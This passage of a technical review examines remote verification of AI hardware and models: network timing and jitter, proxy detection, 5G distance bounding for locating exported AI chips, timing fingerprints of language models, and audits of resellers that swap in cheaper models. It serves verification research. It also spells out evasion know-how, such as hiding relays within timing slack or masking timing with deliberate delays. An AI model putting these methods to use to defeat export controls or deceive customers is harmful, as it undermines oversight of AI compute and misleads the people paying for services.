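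Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that without substantial research progress, states could get around checks built into chips or attached to them. They recommend combining such checks with whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose putting a separate, trusted processor beside each AI chip and sealing both inside a tamper-evident enclosure. They estimate that new chips with this design would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the existing ones in frontier AI development.

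## Network delay as a practical limit

Amodo Design's one-millisecond limit works only when the verifier is in or near the data centre. Over longer distances, network delay exceeds a millisecond and varies, so the verifier has to allow extra time. Network delay also matters for other uses of timing. Websites can use timing to detect visitors who connect through a proxy, a server that forwards someone else's traffic, and researchers have proposed using it to check whether exported AI chips are where their owners say they are.

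### Where delay and jitter come from

The distance between two machines sets a minimum round-trip time. Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 200 kilometres per millisecond, so every 100 kilometres between the machines adds a millisecond to that minimum. Because cables rarely run straight, network researchers often convert internet delays into straight-line distances at four-ninths of the speed of light, or about 133 kilometres per millisecond.

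The rest of the delay varies. Networks carry data in small blocks called packets, and a router queues them when they arrive faster than it can forward them. The sender has to resend any packet that gets lost. A wireless device may have to wait its turn to transmit. *Less is More* (2026), a study of sudden rises in internet delay, lists route changes, congestion, shared bottlenecks and server problems among the causes. *Measuring Response Latencies Under Asymmetric Routing* (Vannarth Shobhana, Chien and colleagues, 2025) adds that programs sharing a server can slow each other down, so the delay can change even during a single connection.

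For *CalcuLatency*, Ramesh, Winter and colleagues (2024) opened a connection between rented servers in Ohio and Paris once a second for 24 hours and timed each opening handshake. The fastest of the 86,400 handshakes took 87 milliseconds and the median was 88. Light in a straight fibre would need roughly 65 milliseconds, so distance accounts for most of the delay. Although 99% of handshakes took less than 94 milliseconds, the slowest took 171.

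Jitter of this kind only adds delay, so the fastest of several probes is the one it affected least. This is why measurers repeat a probe and keep the minimum time. *Less is More* uses the minimum from each 15-minute period. Crosby, Riedi and Wallach (2007), in *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks*, found that a low percentile works even better, because the fastest reading is somewhat erratic.

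A verifier has to set the time bound above the minimum honest response time so that slower honest replies are also accepted. Between Ohio and Paris, a bound that accepted 99% of handshakes would leave about 7 milliseconds of slack, enough for a relay across 700 kilometres of fibre. A bound that accepted all of them would leave 84 milliseconds, enough for 8,400 kilometres.

Repeating a measurement also works less well with a language model than with a ping, a short message that requests a reply. A server does the same trivial work for every ping, but a model may answer a repeated question faster because of caching.

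### What a remote clock can resolve

Research on timing attacks shows how far repeated measurements can overcome jitter. In a timing attack, an outsider tries to learn a secret that affects a server's calculations, such as an encryption key, by measuring how long the server takes to reply.

Crosby and colleagues had a client ask a server to wait for a set time before replying. They used 46 waiting times, from 100 nanoseconds to 8 milliseconds, and collected tens of millions of measurements. After filtering out much of the jitter, they could time the server to within 100 nanoseconds over a local network and 15 to 100 microseconds over the internet. With 1,000 measurements of each waiting time, a simulated attacker could reliably detect a difference of 200 nanoseconds locally and 30 microseconds over the internet.

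Crosby and colleagues found no significant link between jitter and either the length of the delay or the number of routers on the path. The equipment at each end did affect jitter, and one network card produced 10 to 30 times as much as another.

In *Timeless Timing Attacks*, Van Goethem, Pöpper and colleagues (2020) could detect a difference of 10 microseconds by ordinary timing over the internet. They then avoided network jitter by putting two requests in a single packet, so that both reached the server together, and checking which reply the server sent first. With about 40,000 pairs of requests, they could detect a difference of 100 nanoseconds at any distance.

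A test of an agent would need far less precision than this, since forwarding a question to another company's server usually takes milliseconds. But these studies timed the same task thousands of times, and Crosby and colleagues assume that the server always takes the same time to complete it. A language model's processing time can vary by seconds.

Averaging also shows only that one set of replies is slower than another, so a verifier looking for a relay would need a set of honest replies for comparison, and those may soon be out of date.

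### How a timing pattern drifts

Cui, Karame and colleagues (2015), in *Fingerprinting Software-defined Networks*, measured how quickly one timing pattern became unreliable. In the networks they studied, a central controller tells the switches where to send traffic. A packet that matches none of a switch's rules waits a few milliseconds while the controller installs a new one. Cui and colleagues tried to detect this wait from a distance by comparing the round-trip times of two packets.

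The table gives the equal error rate for a network with one hardware switch to update. This is the rate at the setting where misses and false alarms are equally common. Guessing would give 50%.

| Period over which they compared round trips | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.25% |
| 10 minutes | About 5% |
| 3 months | 39.5% |

The shorter tests used 20 machines around the world, and the three-month test used four in Europe. Cui and colleagues attribute the difficulty of detection in the three-month test to changes in routes and traffic, which can alter a round trip by a few milliseconds, about as much as the wait they were trying to detect. If a relay added a few milliseconds to an agent's replies, it would be just as hard to detect by comparing them with timings recorded three months earlier, even if the model and its hardware had stayed the same.

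### Comparing two round trips on one connection

A verifier can avoid relying on an old baseline by measuring the same connection in two ways at nearly the same time. Ramesh and colleagues used this idea in CalcuLatency, a system for detecting visitors who use a distant proxy to appear to be in another country. Most of the proxies they tested were VPNs, commercial services that forward all of a user's internet traffic. A false location can be worth money because some companies pay people to view adverts or take surveys at rates that depend on where they live.

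The method relies on the layered structure of internet connections. The lower layers carry packets between machines, and the application layer carries messages between programs, such as a website and a browser. A proxy answers some lower-layer messages itself but forwards application messages to the user.

1. The website sends the visitor's browser 100 short messages, each containing a fresh random number that the browser has to return. The fastest reply gives the application-layer round trip.
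2. The website measures the lower-layer round trip to the visitor's apparent address, using the opening handshake, five pings and a method of tracing the route that can get through firewalls.
3. It subtracts the lower-layer time from the application-layer time.
4. If the difference is more than 50 milliseconds, it labels the visitor as using a distant proxy.

Ramesh and colleagues give the example of a user in India who connects to an American website through a proxy in Canada. The application messages travel to India and back, which takes 250 milliseconds, but the pings take only 35 because the proxy answers them. The difference is 215 milliseconds. For a direct visitor, the messages and pings go to the same place, so the difference is close to zero. The browser cannot reply early because it does not yet know the random number its reply must contain, and a late reply would only increase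 the difference.

Ramesh and colleagues made 891 measurements on their own devices and collected another 283 from volunteers in 37 countries.

| | Direct connections | Wrongly flagged | Proxy connections | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' devices | 49 | 1 | 842 | 92 (10.9%) |
| Volunteers | 161 | 1 | 122 | 44 (36.1%) |

(The test also flagged a volunteer who claimed to be connecting directly but turned out to be using Apple's iCloud Private Relay, which is a proxy.)

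The system wrongly flagged 2 of 210 direct connections, a false-positive rate of 0.95%, but the sample is small and the true rate could be over 3%. In both cases the system had failed to get a reliable lower-layer reading. Ramesh and colleagues suggest repeating such measurements before judging the visitor.

The reported false-negative rate of 2.9% counts only misses in which the proxy was more than 650 miles (about 1,050 kilometres) from the user. The test missed 14.1% of all proxy connections. Most of the missed connections went through nearby proxies, which matter little to a company looking for people who pretend to be abroad, but a verifier trying to detect every relay would have to count them.

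Ramesh and colleagues conclude that they can reliably detect a proxy 650 miles or more from the user, which seems optimistic. At 133 kilometres per millisecond, that distance adds only about 16 milliseconds to a round trip. A proxy must be about 3,300 kilometres away to add 50 milliseconds, the test's threshold, so the test detects closer proxies only when other delays make up the difference. The distant proxies that the test missed were on average 1,089 miles from the user.

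The measurements also showed that some VPN companies made false claims about where their servers were. Several servers listed in Latin American countries, including Chile and Argentina, answered pings from the American Midwest in 28 to 52 milliseconds. At the usual internet speed, a 52-millisecond round trip limits the distance to about 3,500 kilometres, so the servers could not have been as far south as claimed. This conclusion is safer than a label based on the 50-millisecond threshold because it relies on a fast reply, which limits how far away a server can be.

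### Detecting a proxy from inside the network

Xue, Stanley and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Discriminative Power of Cross-layer RTTs in Fingerprinting Proxy Traffic* that an observer can make a similar comparison without sending any messages. They wanted to warn people who build anti-censorship tools that governments could use the method.

The observer watches encrypted traffic between a user and a proxy. The proxy acknowledges each packet as soon as it arrives, but the website's reply takes longer because it comes from further away. The observer cannot read the messages, so it estimates the application-layer round trip by finding the delay that best lines up outgoing packets with incoming ones. If this estimate exceeds the acknowledgment time by 15 milliseconds or more, the gap counts as evidence of a proxy, and the evidence accumulates over the connection.

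Xue and colleagues chose a setting that would flag no more than 1% of 102 million ordinary connections at an American internet provider. At that setting, the method detected only about 20% of connections through a proxy. The rate usually rose to more than 70% for whole website visits, because one visit opens dozens of connections and the observer needs to catch only one. Many of the missed connections went to content stored close to the proxy, so the trip between the proxy and the content added almost no delay.

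A 1% false-positive rate would still mean about a million false alarms in ten days, and the researchers had sampled only an eighth of the provider's traffic. Email connections caused about a third of the false alarms.

Both methods assume that the proxy does not manipulate its own timing. *Beyond RTT* (Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on residential proxies, which forward traffic through people's home connections. When the proxy altered the timing of its traffic, the cross-layer comparison detected only 8% of proxy connections, down from 99%.

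Ali and colleagues got much better results by comparing the traffic entering and leaving the home device. Their detector scored over 92% under attack on the F1 measure, which combines missed detections and false alarms and is 100% for a perfect detector. An internet provider can use this version because it sees both sides of the device, but an agent's customer sees only the traffic to and from the operator's server.

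### When the server ends the connection

Comparing delays at different network layers would not expose an operator who passes a customer's question to another model. A proxy creates a gap between the delays because the lower-layer exchange stops at the proxy, while the application-layer exchange continues to a machine further away. With an agent, both exchanges usually stop at the operator's server, which contacts the other model over a separate connection. Pings and application messages then travel the same distance, so there is no gap.

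Xue and colleagues exclude from their study any proxy that ends the encrypted connection. *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* (Buchet, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a related exception, a proxy that runs on the user's own computer. When the traffic takes the direct route, both measurements end at the same machine, so the 50-millisecond test does not apply.

If the customer timed the agent's answer instead of a ping, the result would include the trip to the other model, but that trip would be hard to separate from the time the model spends working. Ordinary websites usually reply soon after they acknowledge a request. In Xue and colleagues' measurements of direct connections, the gap was under 15 milliseconds about 95% of the time, so an extra 50 milliseconds would stand out. A server running a language model can acknowledge a question almost at once but take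 over a second to produce the first token. A 15-millisecond threshold would flag that server as a proxy even if it answered the question itself.

Vannarth Shobhana and colleagues found a similar problem with a much simpler server. Even when a client sent one small web request at a time, the response time did not track the network round-trip time.

One published method can detect a server that answers a connection itself instead of passing it on, but it needs a route around that server. *Client-Side Web Proxy Detection from Unprivileged Mobile Devices* (2015) describes a test for proxies inside mobile networks that answer unencrypted web connections but let encrypted ones through to the website. The test opens both kinds of connection to the same site in quick succession, and repeats the pair several times because mobile delays vary so much. If the unencrypted connection opens faster by more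 than the normal variation, something closer than the website must be answering it. An agent's customer usually can't make this comparison, because they have no route to the model that avoids the operator's server.

### Checking where an AI chip is

Timing is better suited to checking a chip's location, because the speed of light limits how far away a quick reply can come from and the chip has very little to calculate. A location check does not show which model the chip is running.

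The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, but the rules apply to sales and do not track the chips afterwards. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server company. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million worth of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) note in *5G CATS* that investigators have had to reconstruct such cases months or years later from shipping and payment records.

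A timed location check is a form of distance bounding, with the chip as the prover. An owner who has moved the chip to a banned country can try to pass the check by relaying messages through the approved site and hiding the added delay within the margin allowed for network jitter.

Rajaraman and colleagues try to reduce that jitter by keeping the messages away from the owner's equipment. In their design, the package that holds the GPU also holds a 5G radio, a cryptographic processor and a mechanism that can stop the chip from computing. Each approved data centre has its own 5G cell, which a licensed carrier runs. The chip needs about 10 microseconds to encrypt a reply, so a cheat with a faster processor could save at most enough time to add about a kilometre of fibre.

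### The distance a relay can hide

Let T be the time bound, T_min the fastest honest round trip, d the length of the relay and c_f the speed of light in fibre. The messages travel along the relay in both directions, so it adds 2d/c_f to the round trip. The reply still arrives in time if

T_min + 2d/c_f ≤ T.

Solving for d gives the longest relay that could pass, which Rajaraman and colleagues call the hideable distance:

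d_hide = c_f (T − T_min) / 2.

This is the acceptance rule for distance bounding, rearranged for fibre. Each millisecond of slack hides 100 kilometres of relay.

Rajaraman and colleagues simulated 20 cells with 1,000 checks in each. They set the time bound at the 99.9th percentile of honest replies, so that it rejected one in a thousand. On an ordinary 5G network the bound was 56.40 milliseconds and the slack was 39.28 milliseconds, which gives

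d_hide = 200 × 39.28 / 2 = 3,928 kilometres.

That is about the distance from Los Angeles to New York. Radio scheduling causes most of the timing slack. In the simulated network, a device could transmit only once every 10 milliseconds and had to request permission first. The chip's side of the exchange took 35.92 milliseconds of the 40.25-millisecond median. A reply that reached the radio slightly late often caught the transmission slot it would have caught anyway, so a relay of 750 kilometres added less than a millisecond to the median.

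The formula gives a worst case because it assumes that every relayed reply is otherwise as fast as the fastest honest one. Here, that fastest time comes from just 2 of 20,000 replies. When Rajaraman and colleagues simulated relays of different lengths, the verifier rejected 0.4% of replies at 1,000 kilometres, 51% at 1,500 and all of them at 2,000. In practice, a relay on this network could easily go undetected at 1,000 kilometres but not at 3,900.

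### Reducing the slack

5G also has a low-latency service intended for uses such as remote surgery and industrial control. It divides time into shorter slots and lets devices transmit more often. Using settings that approximate this service, Rajaraman and colleagues cut the slack to 2.60 milliseconds and the hideable distance to 260 kilometres. The result depends strongly on slot length, as the table shows.

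| Slot length | Time bound | Hideable distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 21.10 ms | 973 km |
| 0.5 ms | 10.83 ms | 499 km |
| 0.25 ms (main design) | 5.72 ms | 260 km |
| 0.125 ms | 3.79 ms | 165 km |

Moving the verifier further from the cell made much less difference to the hideable distance. With 1,000 kilometres of fibre between them, the time bound rose to 15.95 milliseconds, but the slack stayed at about 2.6 milliseconds. The extra distance delayed every reply by the same known amount, so the verifier could add that amount to the bound.

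In the main design, a single check rejected about 1% of replies relayed over 50 kilometres, 27% at 150 kilometres and all at 300 kilometres or more. Repeated checks can detect shorter relays if the system tolerates occasional failures by honest chips. If each check wrongly rejects one reply in a thousand, an honest chip has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 checks.

PowerCATS, an earlier proposal that times signals over the power line, permanently erases a chip's key after a failed check. When Rajaraman and colleagues applied that rule to their simulated timings, the rule disabled 11 of 20 honest chips on the low-latency network. Their own design gives a chip a short licence to operate each time it passes a check, so a single failure only pauses the chip until it passes again. The verifier flags a chip as suspicious if it fails at least 9 of its last 1,000 checks.

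This rule flagged none of the honest chips. It flagged 14 of 20 chips relayed over 50 kilometres and all 20 at 100 kilometres, which is well within the distance that can be hidden from a single check. If failures are independent, an honest chip would trigger the rule about once in a million sets of 1,000 checks. Failures may not be independent on a busy network, where congestion can delay many replies in a row.

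The simulation had only one chip in each cell and no other traffic, whereas a real cell might serve thousands of chips. The simulator also lacked two features of the low-latency service that should shorten the delay, so delays on a real network could be longer or shorter than the simulated ones. Most public networks do not offer this service. Someone would also have to measure how long honest replies take at each site to set the time bound, and Rajaraman and colleagues have not found a way to keep the chip's owner from interfering.

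### Location checks by chip makers and legislators

The existing tools are much easier to evade. Nvidia offers an optional service in which software on the owner's computers reports the status of the chips, but the owner can disable or remove that software. Nvidia's hardware attestation can show what firmware a chip is running and whether its security mode is on, but not the chip's location.

The Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447), proposed in the US Congress, would require location verification by whatever techniques are feasible and appropriate. In an assessment, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology favours timing replies to servers in known places and combining this with physical inspection. Rajaraman and colleagues describe such timing as the state of the art. It needs no 5G radio, but the replies pass through the owner's computer and the public internet, which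 both add jitter. The timing shows only where a chip appears to be, and exporters, regulators or inspectors have to act on the result.

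## Recognising a language model by the timing of its output

Telling models apart, unlike checking a chip's location, requires a timing pattern that differs between models. Researchers have looked for one in the times between tokens in streamed answers. In *LLMs Have Rhythm*, Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025) measured these times for 26 models and trained classifiers to recognise the models from them.

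### Why models differ in rhythm

A model produces its tokens one at a time, so if the server sends each one as soon as it is ready, the gaps between arrivals reflect how long the model takes to compute each token. That time depends on the model's size and design and on the hardware.

Let tᵢ be the moment when the server produces token i, l the usual network delay, and εᵢ the jitter affecting that token. The token arrives at tᵢ + l + εᵢ, so the gap before the next arrival is

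(tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ) + (εᵢ₊₁ − εᵢ).

The usual delay l cancels out. A distant server therefore produces the same gaps as a near one, apart from the jitter.

Alhazbi and colleagues ran six small models on the same GPU and had them all repeat the same text. The gaps between tokens still differed in length and regularity from model to model, and some models had occasional long gaps. Because the text and hardware were the same, this is good evidence that the model itself affects the timing.

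They then measured 16 open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on a consumer GPU. The table gives the average gap in milliseconds for six of them, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Model | Same machine | Local network | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.9 (0.4) | 3.2 (5.7) | 57 (101) |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 4.2 (0.8) | 5.0 (9.4) | 84 (134) |
| Phi-3.5 3.8B | 4.4 (1.1) | 4.8 (6.5) | 88 (138) |
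| Llama 2 7B | 6.2 (0.6) | 6.4 (5.0) | 125 (187) |
| Mistral 7B | 6.3 (0.6) | 6.6 (5.5) | 115 (187) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.9 (0.7) | 10.3 (6.9) | 176 (306) |

Larger models are generally slower, but average speed cannot identify a model on its own. The average times for Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on the same machine differ by about 0.1 milliseconds, far less than the usual variation in either. Sending the output over a local network barely changed the averages but raised the standard deviations roughly tenfold.

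For the internet test, the server was in Qatar and the client in Sweden. The average gap became 13 to 21 times as long, which Alhazbi and colleagues attribute to network conditions. Jitter alone cannot explain this increase, because a delay that lengthens one gap shortens the next. Each packet probably carried many tokens, so the client was timing groups of tokens.

### From packets to a prediction

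Encryption hides the text of an answer but not the size of each packet or the time it arrives. Alhazbi and colleagues recorded both with ordinary network-monitoring software, so their method uses packet size as well as timing.

1. The software divides the recording into half-second windows, starting a new one every tenth of a second.
2. For each window it calculates 36 features, such as the average gap, how regular the gaps are, how much the packets bunch together, and whether large packets follow long gaps.
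3. It joins 128 consecutive windows into one example, which covers about 13 seconds of traffic.
4. A neural network reads the example forwards and backwards, gives more weight to the most informative parts, and assigns a probability to each model it knows.

The features were essential. When the researchers instead gave the network the raw times and sizes from the internet test, it memorised the training examples and did poorly on other examples.

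Neighbouring examples share 124 of their 128 windows, so a test example held back from the same recording could be almost identical to a training example. Alhazbi and colleagues avoided this problem in their final tests by collecting new traffic. For the commercial models, they trained on about 3,000 seconds of traffic per model and used 1,000 seconds for each test.

The gpt-5.5 replies in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance* typically finished in 3.3 seconds, so a verifier would have to combine several replies of that length to make one thirteen-second example.

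### Results for small and commercial models

The ten commercial models were three versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and four from Mistral. The researchers used them all through the companies' websites. The table gives F1 scores.

| Models | Test condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 small | Same machine | Gaps measured, no classifier score |
| 16 small | Local network | Gaps measured, no classifier score |
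| 16 small | Internet, Qatar to Sweden | Above 85% for most models, 60–70% for the Phi family |
| 10 commercial | A different day | 85% |
| 10 commercial | A different network, in Sweden instead of Qatar | 74% |
| 10 commercial | Through a VPN server in Germany | 71% |

Guessing among ten models would be right about 10% of the time, so the method works to some extent. The results for the small models over the internet are good considering how much the connection distorted the gaps. But the drop from 85% to 74% means a customer in another country could not simply reuse someone else's fingerprints.

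### What the classifier learned

Each company has its own website and servers, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the company instead of the model. Most of its mistakes confused one model with another from the same company. But a classifier that could identify only the company, and guessed among its models, would be right about 30% of the time. The scores are much higher than that, so the traffic must also differ between models from the same company. Those models may run on different hardware or serve different numbers of customers, and the study cannot separate these effects from the effect of the model.

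Hardware has a large effect on timing. When Alhazbi and colleagues ran the small models on an ordinary processor instead of a GPU, the average gap between tokens rose from 3–10 milliseconds to 20–140 milliseconds. This change was bigger than the difference between models on the GPU, where the slowest took 3.4 times as long per token as the fastest.

The gap between tokens also depends on how many other customers are using the server. *GPU-to-Grid* (2026) explains that a server processes requests in batches, and that each request gets one new token each time the server finishes processing the batch. The gap is therefore the batch size divided by the total number of tokens produced per second. If a server handles 20 requests at once and produces 800 tokens a second, each customer gets a token every 25 milliseconds. If the batch doubles to 40 requests but output rises only to 1,200 tokens a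 second, the gap grows to about 33 milliseconds, even though the model is the same.

Streaming software can hide the gaps between individual tokens. According to *Whisper Leak* (2025), Google, Anthropic and Alibaba group tokens before sending them, probably to reduce the number of network messages. The customer sees only one gap for each group.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tested how much timing helps to identify a language model from its encrypted traffic. They recorded traffic from ten open models and calculated 168 features of each reply. Using all the features, they identified the model 95.7% of the time. Using only the 28 timing features, they identified it 66.5% of the time, and removing those features from the full set did not change its accuracy.

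The best features described bursts (unbroken runs of packets in one direction) and reached 94.2% on their own. They contain some timing information because they include how long bursts last, but the number of bytes in each burst was enough for 86.9%. The size of the smallest burst in a reply was almost constant for each model and took eight different values across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues suspect that details of the serving software cause this, and they describe the result as a fingerprint of the deployed system, not of the model's architecture alone.

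A customer's connection to an agent usually ends at the operator's server. The operator's software repackages the text, so the packet sizes the customer sees may reveal little about the server that ran the model.

### Speculative decoding

The prompt can also change the timing of the output. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) studied this as a privacy problem, asking whether someone watching encrypted traffic could learn what a user was discussing.

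One cause is speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a large model with the help of a small one:

1. The small model drafts the next few tokens.
2. The large model checks them all at once, which is much faster than writing them one by one.
3. The server keeps the draft up to the first token that the large model rejects, and replaces that token with the large model's choice.
4. The small model starts a new draft from there.

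Suppose the large model takes 40 milliseconds for each check and the small one takes 4 milliseconds for each token. Drafting and checking five tokens then takes 60 milliseconds. If the large model accepts all five, the average is 12 milliseconds per token. If it rejects the first, the server spends all 60 milliseconds on one token, which is slower than using the large model alone. Text therefore arrives faster when it is easier to predict.

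Carlini and Nasr timed the first 100 tokens of GPT-4's answers to easy requests, such as counting to 100, and harder ones, such as writing a program to test for prime numbers. The June 2023 version was equally fast on both. A later preview was 10% faster on the easy requests than on the harder ones, and the version released in April 2024 was twice as fast. OpenAI had not disclosed its method but had evidently adopted speculative decoding or something similar.

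If a verifier fingerprints a model using one kind of prompt, the same model could produce a different rhythm when given another kind. Pouryousef and colleagues found that adding instructions before and after the prompts cut their accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%. Alhazbi and colleagues used varied prompts, which should help, but they do not report accuracy by type of prompt.

The provider can also change the drafting without changing the named model. *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* (2026) measures delays with drafts of 1 to 10 tokens, acceptance rates from 50% to 100%, and a range of server loads. Draft length, acceptance rate and server load can each alter the timing of the same large model.

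### Changes of date, hardware and delay

Alhazbi and colleagues tested their fingerprints of commercial models on another day but not over a longer period. Carlini and Nasr repeated their measurements for a month, using timing patterns that distinguished between prompts instead of models. The patterns for Claude still worked at the end. Those for GPT-4 gradually became less reliable, and those for GPT-3.5 suddenly became useless, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. Fingerprints of models could become unreliable in the same way.

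There appears to be no published test of whether a classifier trained on inter-token times from one type of GPU can recognise the same models on another, or whether one trained on an open model at one hosting company works at a second. Alhazbi and colleagues say that a verifier can recalibrate when the hardware changes, but a customer may not know that it has changed.

They also did not test deliberate delay. They assume that a dishonest provider would not disguise its timing, because customers would notice the poorer service. Carlini and Nasr's work makes this assumption doubtful. As a privacy measure, they proposed sending tokens at a constant rate, with an empty message whenever no token was ready. At one message every 80 milliseconds, this added only 4 to 13 milliseconds per token and less than 10% to the traffic. Few customers would notice the delay, and the gaps between messages would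 no longer reveal the model's own timing.

The evidence on deliberate buffering is indirect because it concerns the risk that an observer could identify a conversation's topic, rather than the model. *Whisper Leak* simulated grouping tokens and found that groups of five or more removed most of this risk for the models tested. Pouryousef and colleagues leave tests of grouping and random delays to future work.

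### The pauses of browser agents

A browser agent uses a language model to operate a web browser. The website cannot see the model's text, but it can record each click, scroll and key press. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) used these records to identify the model behind an agent. They tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, on two sets of questions to answer using Wikipedia and two sets of shopping tasks on Amazon.

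All the agents used the same harness, the program that passes screenshots to the model and carries out its commands. A classifier received 41 features of each visit. When no delays were added, the most useful features concerned timing, such as how much the pauses between actions varied, the average time between clicks, and the wait before the first action.

The paper's headline score of 96% is for one easily recognised model. The average F1 across all 14 models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the set of tasks, compared with about 7% for guessing. The classifier needed a fairly long visit to do this well. Its average score was 27% after 10 recorded events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100.

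The fingerprints depended heavily on the conditions in which the researchers had collected them:

| Change between training and testing | Models | Average F1 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 73–79% | 7% |
| Different tasks on the same website | 14 | 41–56% | 7% |
| A different website | 14 | 26–30% | 7% |
| A different harness | 6 | 10–21% | 17% |
| Different software for running the model | 3 | 83–84% | 33% |

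Changing the harness made the classifier useless, but training it on both harnesses brought the score back to between 74% and 81%. The result in the last row suggests that the classifier was not just recognising the software that served the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not vary the GPU type or server location, and they note that either could change the timing.

The researchers tested deliberate delay by adding random pauses between the agents' actions, which sharply reduced the score of a classifier that had never encountered such pauses. When they retrained it on delayed visits, it recovered most of its accuracy, partly by relying more on where the agents clicked and which keys they pressed. A customer who receives only streamed text does not have this additional evidence.

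Other studies combine timing with different clues. In *FP-Agent*, Wang (2026) distinguished seven browsing agents from humans and from one another by how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. These were complete products, each with its own harness, so the differences may not come from the models. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) uses request timing as one of four sources of evidence, alongside connection details and behaviour on the page.

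### Unknown models and relays

A classifier like that of Alhazbi and colleagues always picks a model from its list. If an operator substitutes a model that is not on the list, the classifier will pick the listed model that the substitute most resembles, which could be the advertised one.

Lugoloobi and colleagues tried to detect models missing from the classifier's training data by leaving out each of the 14 models in turn. Detection was usually better than chance but weak. On most sets of tasks, most models had an AUC above 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5. The highest AUC was 0.84, for GPT-5.4. Seed-2.0-Lite was one of the easiest models to recognise when it was in the training data, but when it was left out, its AUC was between 0.38 and 0.47 on three of the four sets.

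A match therefore means that a service's traffic resembles one known candidate more than the others, if the verifier measured them all under similar conditions. It does not show that the operator runs the model. Alhazbi and colleagues designed their method to catch a service that claims to have its own advanced model but secretly forwards questions to a company such as OpenAI. They did not test this kind of relay, but they expect the relayed output to keep the original model's timing pattern. The method would then expose an operator who lied about which model produced the answers, but not one who named the right model and falsely claimed to run it.

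If a relay delays every token by the same 20 milliseconds, the gaps between tokens do not change, so they cannot reveal the relay. Methods that examine the words of the answers, such as the one in *One Token Is Enough* (2026), have the same limitation, because a faithful relay does not change the words either.

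## Checking resellers of model access

An operator who relays questions to another model may buy the answers from a reseller, who may be dishonest even if the operator is honest. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, explain that customers use resellers to get lower prices, pay more easily or reach models that are unavailable in their region.

A reseller, like an operator who relays questions, can read and change everything that passes through its server. The reseller also reports the model's name and the number of tokens used, so neither is independent evidence of what the customer received.

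### Why substitution pays

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists prices for September 2026. GPT-6 Sol cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Luna, from the same company, cost $0.10 and $0.50. A reseller that charged for Sol but served Luna would cut its costs by 95% for the same number of tokens. Swapping only one request in ten would still save 9.5%.

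A reseller can also save money by switching from the promised model to a cheaper one partway through a long conversation. Each request repeats everything said so far, so later turns use more input tokens. In the eight-turn conversations studied in *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026), the last four turns accounted for 79% of all input tokens, and switching after the fourth turn would cut the bill by 52% to 61%.

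### How common it is

Wu and colleagues bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 through 20 resellers. They asked questions that the genuine models usually get right and cheaper models often get wrong, and compared the answers with those from the official services. Seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price gave clearly different results for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. At the worst reseller, the model sold as Opus 5 got 41% of the answers right, compared with 100% for the official service. The difference between the two price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the researchers did not pick the resellers at random.

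When they repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, six of those nine resellers still gave different results. Another reseller had passed the first time, but the answers it sold as Astra's were now 25 percentage points less accurate than the official ones. It sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and sometimes got the same question right. This would be consistent with the reseller sending some of its requests to an older model.

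A reseller's results can differ for reasons other than substituting another model. One reseller stood out only when refusals counted as wrong answers, and another seemed to wrap each question in instructions meant for a coding tool.

In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) found far less on OpenRouter, a large reseller that passes requests for open models to various hosting companies. Parikh checked 96 pairings of host and model, and 92 matched the advertised model. Of the other four, one was probably the right model with its reasoning turned off, and two remain unresolved.

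The last was a host that sold Google's Gemma 4 as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Its answers resembled Gemma's, and it called itself Gemma 4 in two out of three replies. It also billed 20, 43 and 24 tokens for three test messages, the same as Gemma's own hosts, whereas Maverick uses 15, 40 and 21. The host told Parikh that it was serving Meta's official release, but did not address the token counts. It had disappeared from OpenRouter by 20 October.

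One bad host can affect many customers. On the day of the audit, Parikh sent ten requests for Maverick and let OpenRouter choose the host. Four of the responses had Gemma's token counts.

The two audits' results probably differ so much because they tested different kinds of models. Many companies can run an open model cheaply and legitimately, whereas Wu and colleagues tested two expensive closed models, where a dishonest reseller has more to gain.

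### Timing ten resellers

In a study from April 2026, Lin and colleagues audited ten resellers by both answers and response times. They asked each one 55 questions on mathematics, science, geography and recent events, five times each and from a single location. They summarised the response times with the coefficient of variation,

CV = σ / μ,

where μ is the mean time and σ the standard deviation. Dividing by the mean makes it possible to compare a slow service with a fast one.

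If one model answers the same question repeatedly under the same settings, its response times should form a stable pattern. Switching between models should spread the times out and raise the CV. If the models differ enough in speed, the times should also cluster around two or more values.

An invented example shows what the CV can detect. Suppose the advertised model takes 2 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 seconds, and a cheaper model takes 1 second on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds.

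| Requests sent to the cheaper model | Mean time | CV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 s | 0.30 |
| 10% | 1.9 s | 0.34 |
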